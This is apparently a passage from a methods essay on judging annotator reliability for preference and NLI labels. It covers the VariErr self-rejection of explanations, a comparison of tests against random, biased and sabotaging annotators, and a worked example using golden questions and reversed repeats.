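On contested questions, an annotator's explanation may be more useful than their answer. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each, producing 1,933 explanations.

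At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. Any other label counts as legitimate variation.

In one case, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents, but later rejected that explanation. The label therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

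Annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other annotators accepted 83%. Of the 878 different labels across the 500 items, 129 were errors. The items had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so a good deal of the disagreement remained after the check.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to study where errors come from. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors depended mainly on the item, with a standard deviation on a log-odds scale of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When they instead counted explanations that the annotators who wrote them later rejected, errors depended mainly on the annotator, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. By that estimate, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations,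 and someone one standard deviation higher rejects about 21%.

Disagreeing with the consensus is therefore weaker evidence about an annotator than rejecting one's own reasons. With only four annotators, the second estimate is rough, and a high rejection rate may come from strict self-criticism instead of careless work. Chew and colleagues also propose checking whether pairs of annotators regularly accept each other's reasons, which would suggest that they share their own standard.

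The method is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, and at that rate MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons would take about 3,400 hours. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to automate the search by having GPT-4, a language model from 2023, rate the explanations. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when labels were ranked by the other annotators' judgements and 15 expected by chance. Nearly all of the other 54 were valid labels on items with several valid answers, so GPT-4 often flagged valid variation as error. Current models are much stronger and may do better.

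The four annotators were three master's students and the paper's first author, who had no reason to deceive anyone. But a saboteur can write a plausible reason, or have a chatbot write one, and approve it a month later. Judgements by other people are harder to fake, but they bring back some of the majority's influence.

### How the tests compare

The table assumes that the developer shuffles the order of the answers and has enough labels for each test.

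| Test | Clicks at random | Always clicks left | Reverses every label | Sincere dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reward model | Fails | Fails | Fails | Often fails |
| Agreement with own group (NUTMEG) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes if the group shares the view |
| Predictability (ARTICLE) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Exact repeats | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
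| Repeats in the opposite order | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Golden questions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes if the answers are uncontested |
| Reasons, judged by others | Usually fails | Usually fails | Depends on how well they argue | Usually passes |

Repeats in the opposite order and golden questions complement each other. Under ideal conditions, a random clicker scores 50% on both, someone who always clicks left scores 0% on the repeats and 50% on the golden questions, someone who reverses every label scores 100% on the repeats and 0% on the golden questions, and a dissenter scores 100% on both. A saboteur who reverses only a few chosen labels will score like the dissenter on both tests.

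### A decision about one annotator

In the earlier example of 500 annotators with 200 labels each, the residual test flagged about 20 dissenters and 3 manipulators who flipped one label in five at random. Suppose the developer gives everyone on this list 20 golden questions, which careful people answer correctly 95% of the time, and requires 17 correct answers. A dissenter has a 98% chance of passing. A manipulator who keeps flipping at the same rate answers 77% correctly and has a 29% chance of passing. Nearly all of the dissenters would pass and be cleared, while about two of the three manipulators would fail and stay on the list.

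Suppose an annotator agreed with the reward model on 110 of 200 pairs, when it predicted 140 agreements. Their z is −4.6, well below the cutoff, but they get 19 of the 20 golden questions right. Someone who reached 110 agreements by clicking at random on three quarters of the pairs, or by flipping 37.5% of their labels at random, would average about 61% on the golden questions and have less than a 0.1% chance of getting at least 19 right. The developer also repeats 25 pairs on which the annotator had stated a strong preference, showing each pair in the opposite order. The annotator makes the same choice on 18 of them (72%), close to the 74% expected of careful people. That result is about 12 times as likely from a careful person as from a random clicker.

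Indiscriminate bad work is now an unlikely explanation, so the developer looks at where the disagreements are. If most of them concern one subject, the developer can ask the annotator for reasons on ten of those pairs and have four people judge the reasons, including some who share the annotator's background if possible. At the speed of the VariErr annotators, this would take under two hours of work in total. If the reasons make sense, the developer should keep the annotator and give their labels full weight.

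If the disputed choices all favor one company's products and the stated reasons don't fit the answers, the case needs review. The developer can set aside the labels on that subject while someone reads them and checks whether other annotators made the same choices.

Down-weighting suits an annotator who passes the golden questions but often contradicts themselves on the repeats. If they repeated 62% of their choices instead of 74%, they would be 12 points above chance instead of 24, which suggests a weight of one half. With 25 repeats, the standard error is about 10 points, so the developer should collect more repeats before relying on that weight.

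Removal is reasonable if the annotator gets only about 10 of the 20 golden questions right and does no better than chance on the repeats. An annotator who gets only 1 right may have misread which button means "better", so the developer should ask before removing them. If that is what happened, the developer can reverse the old labels, correct the misunderstanding and keep the annotator.
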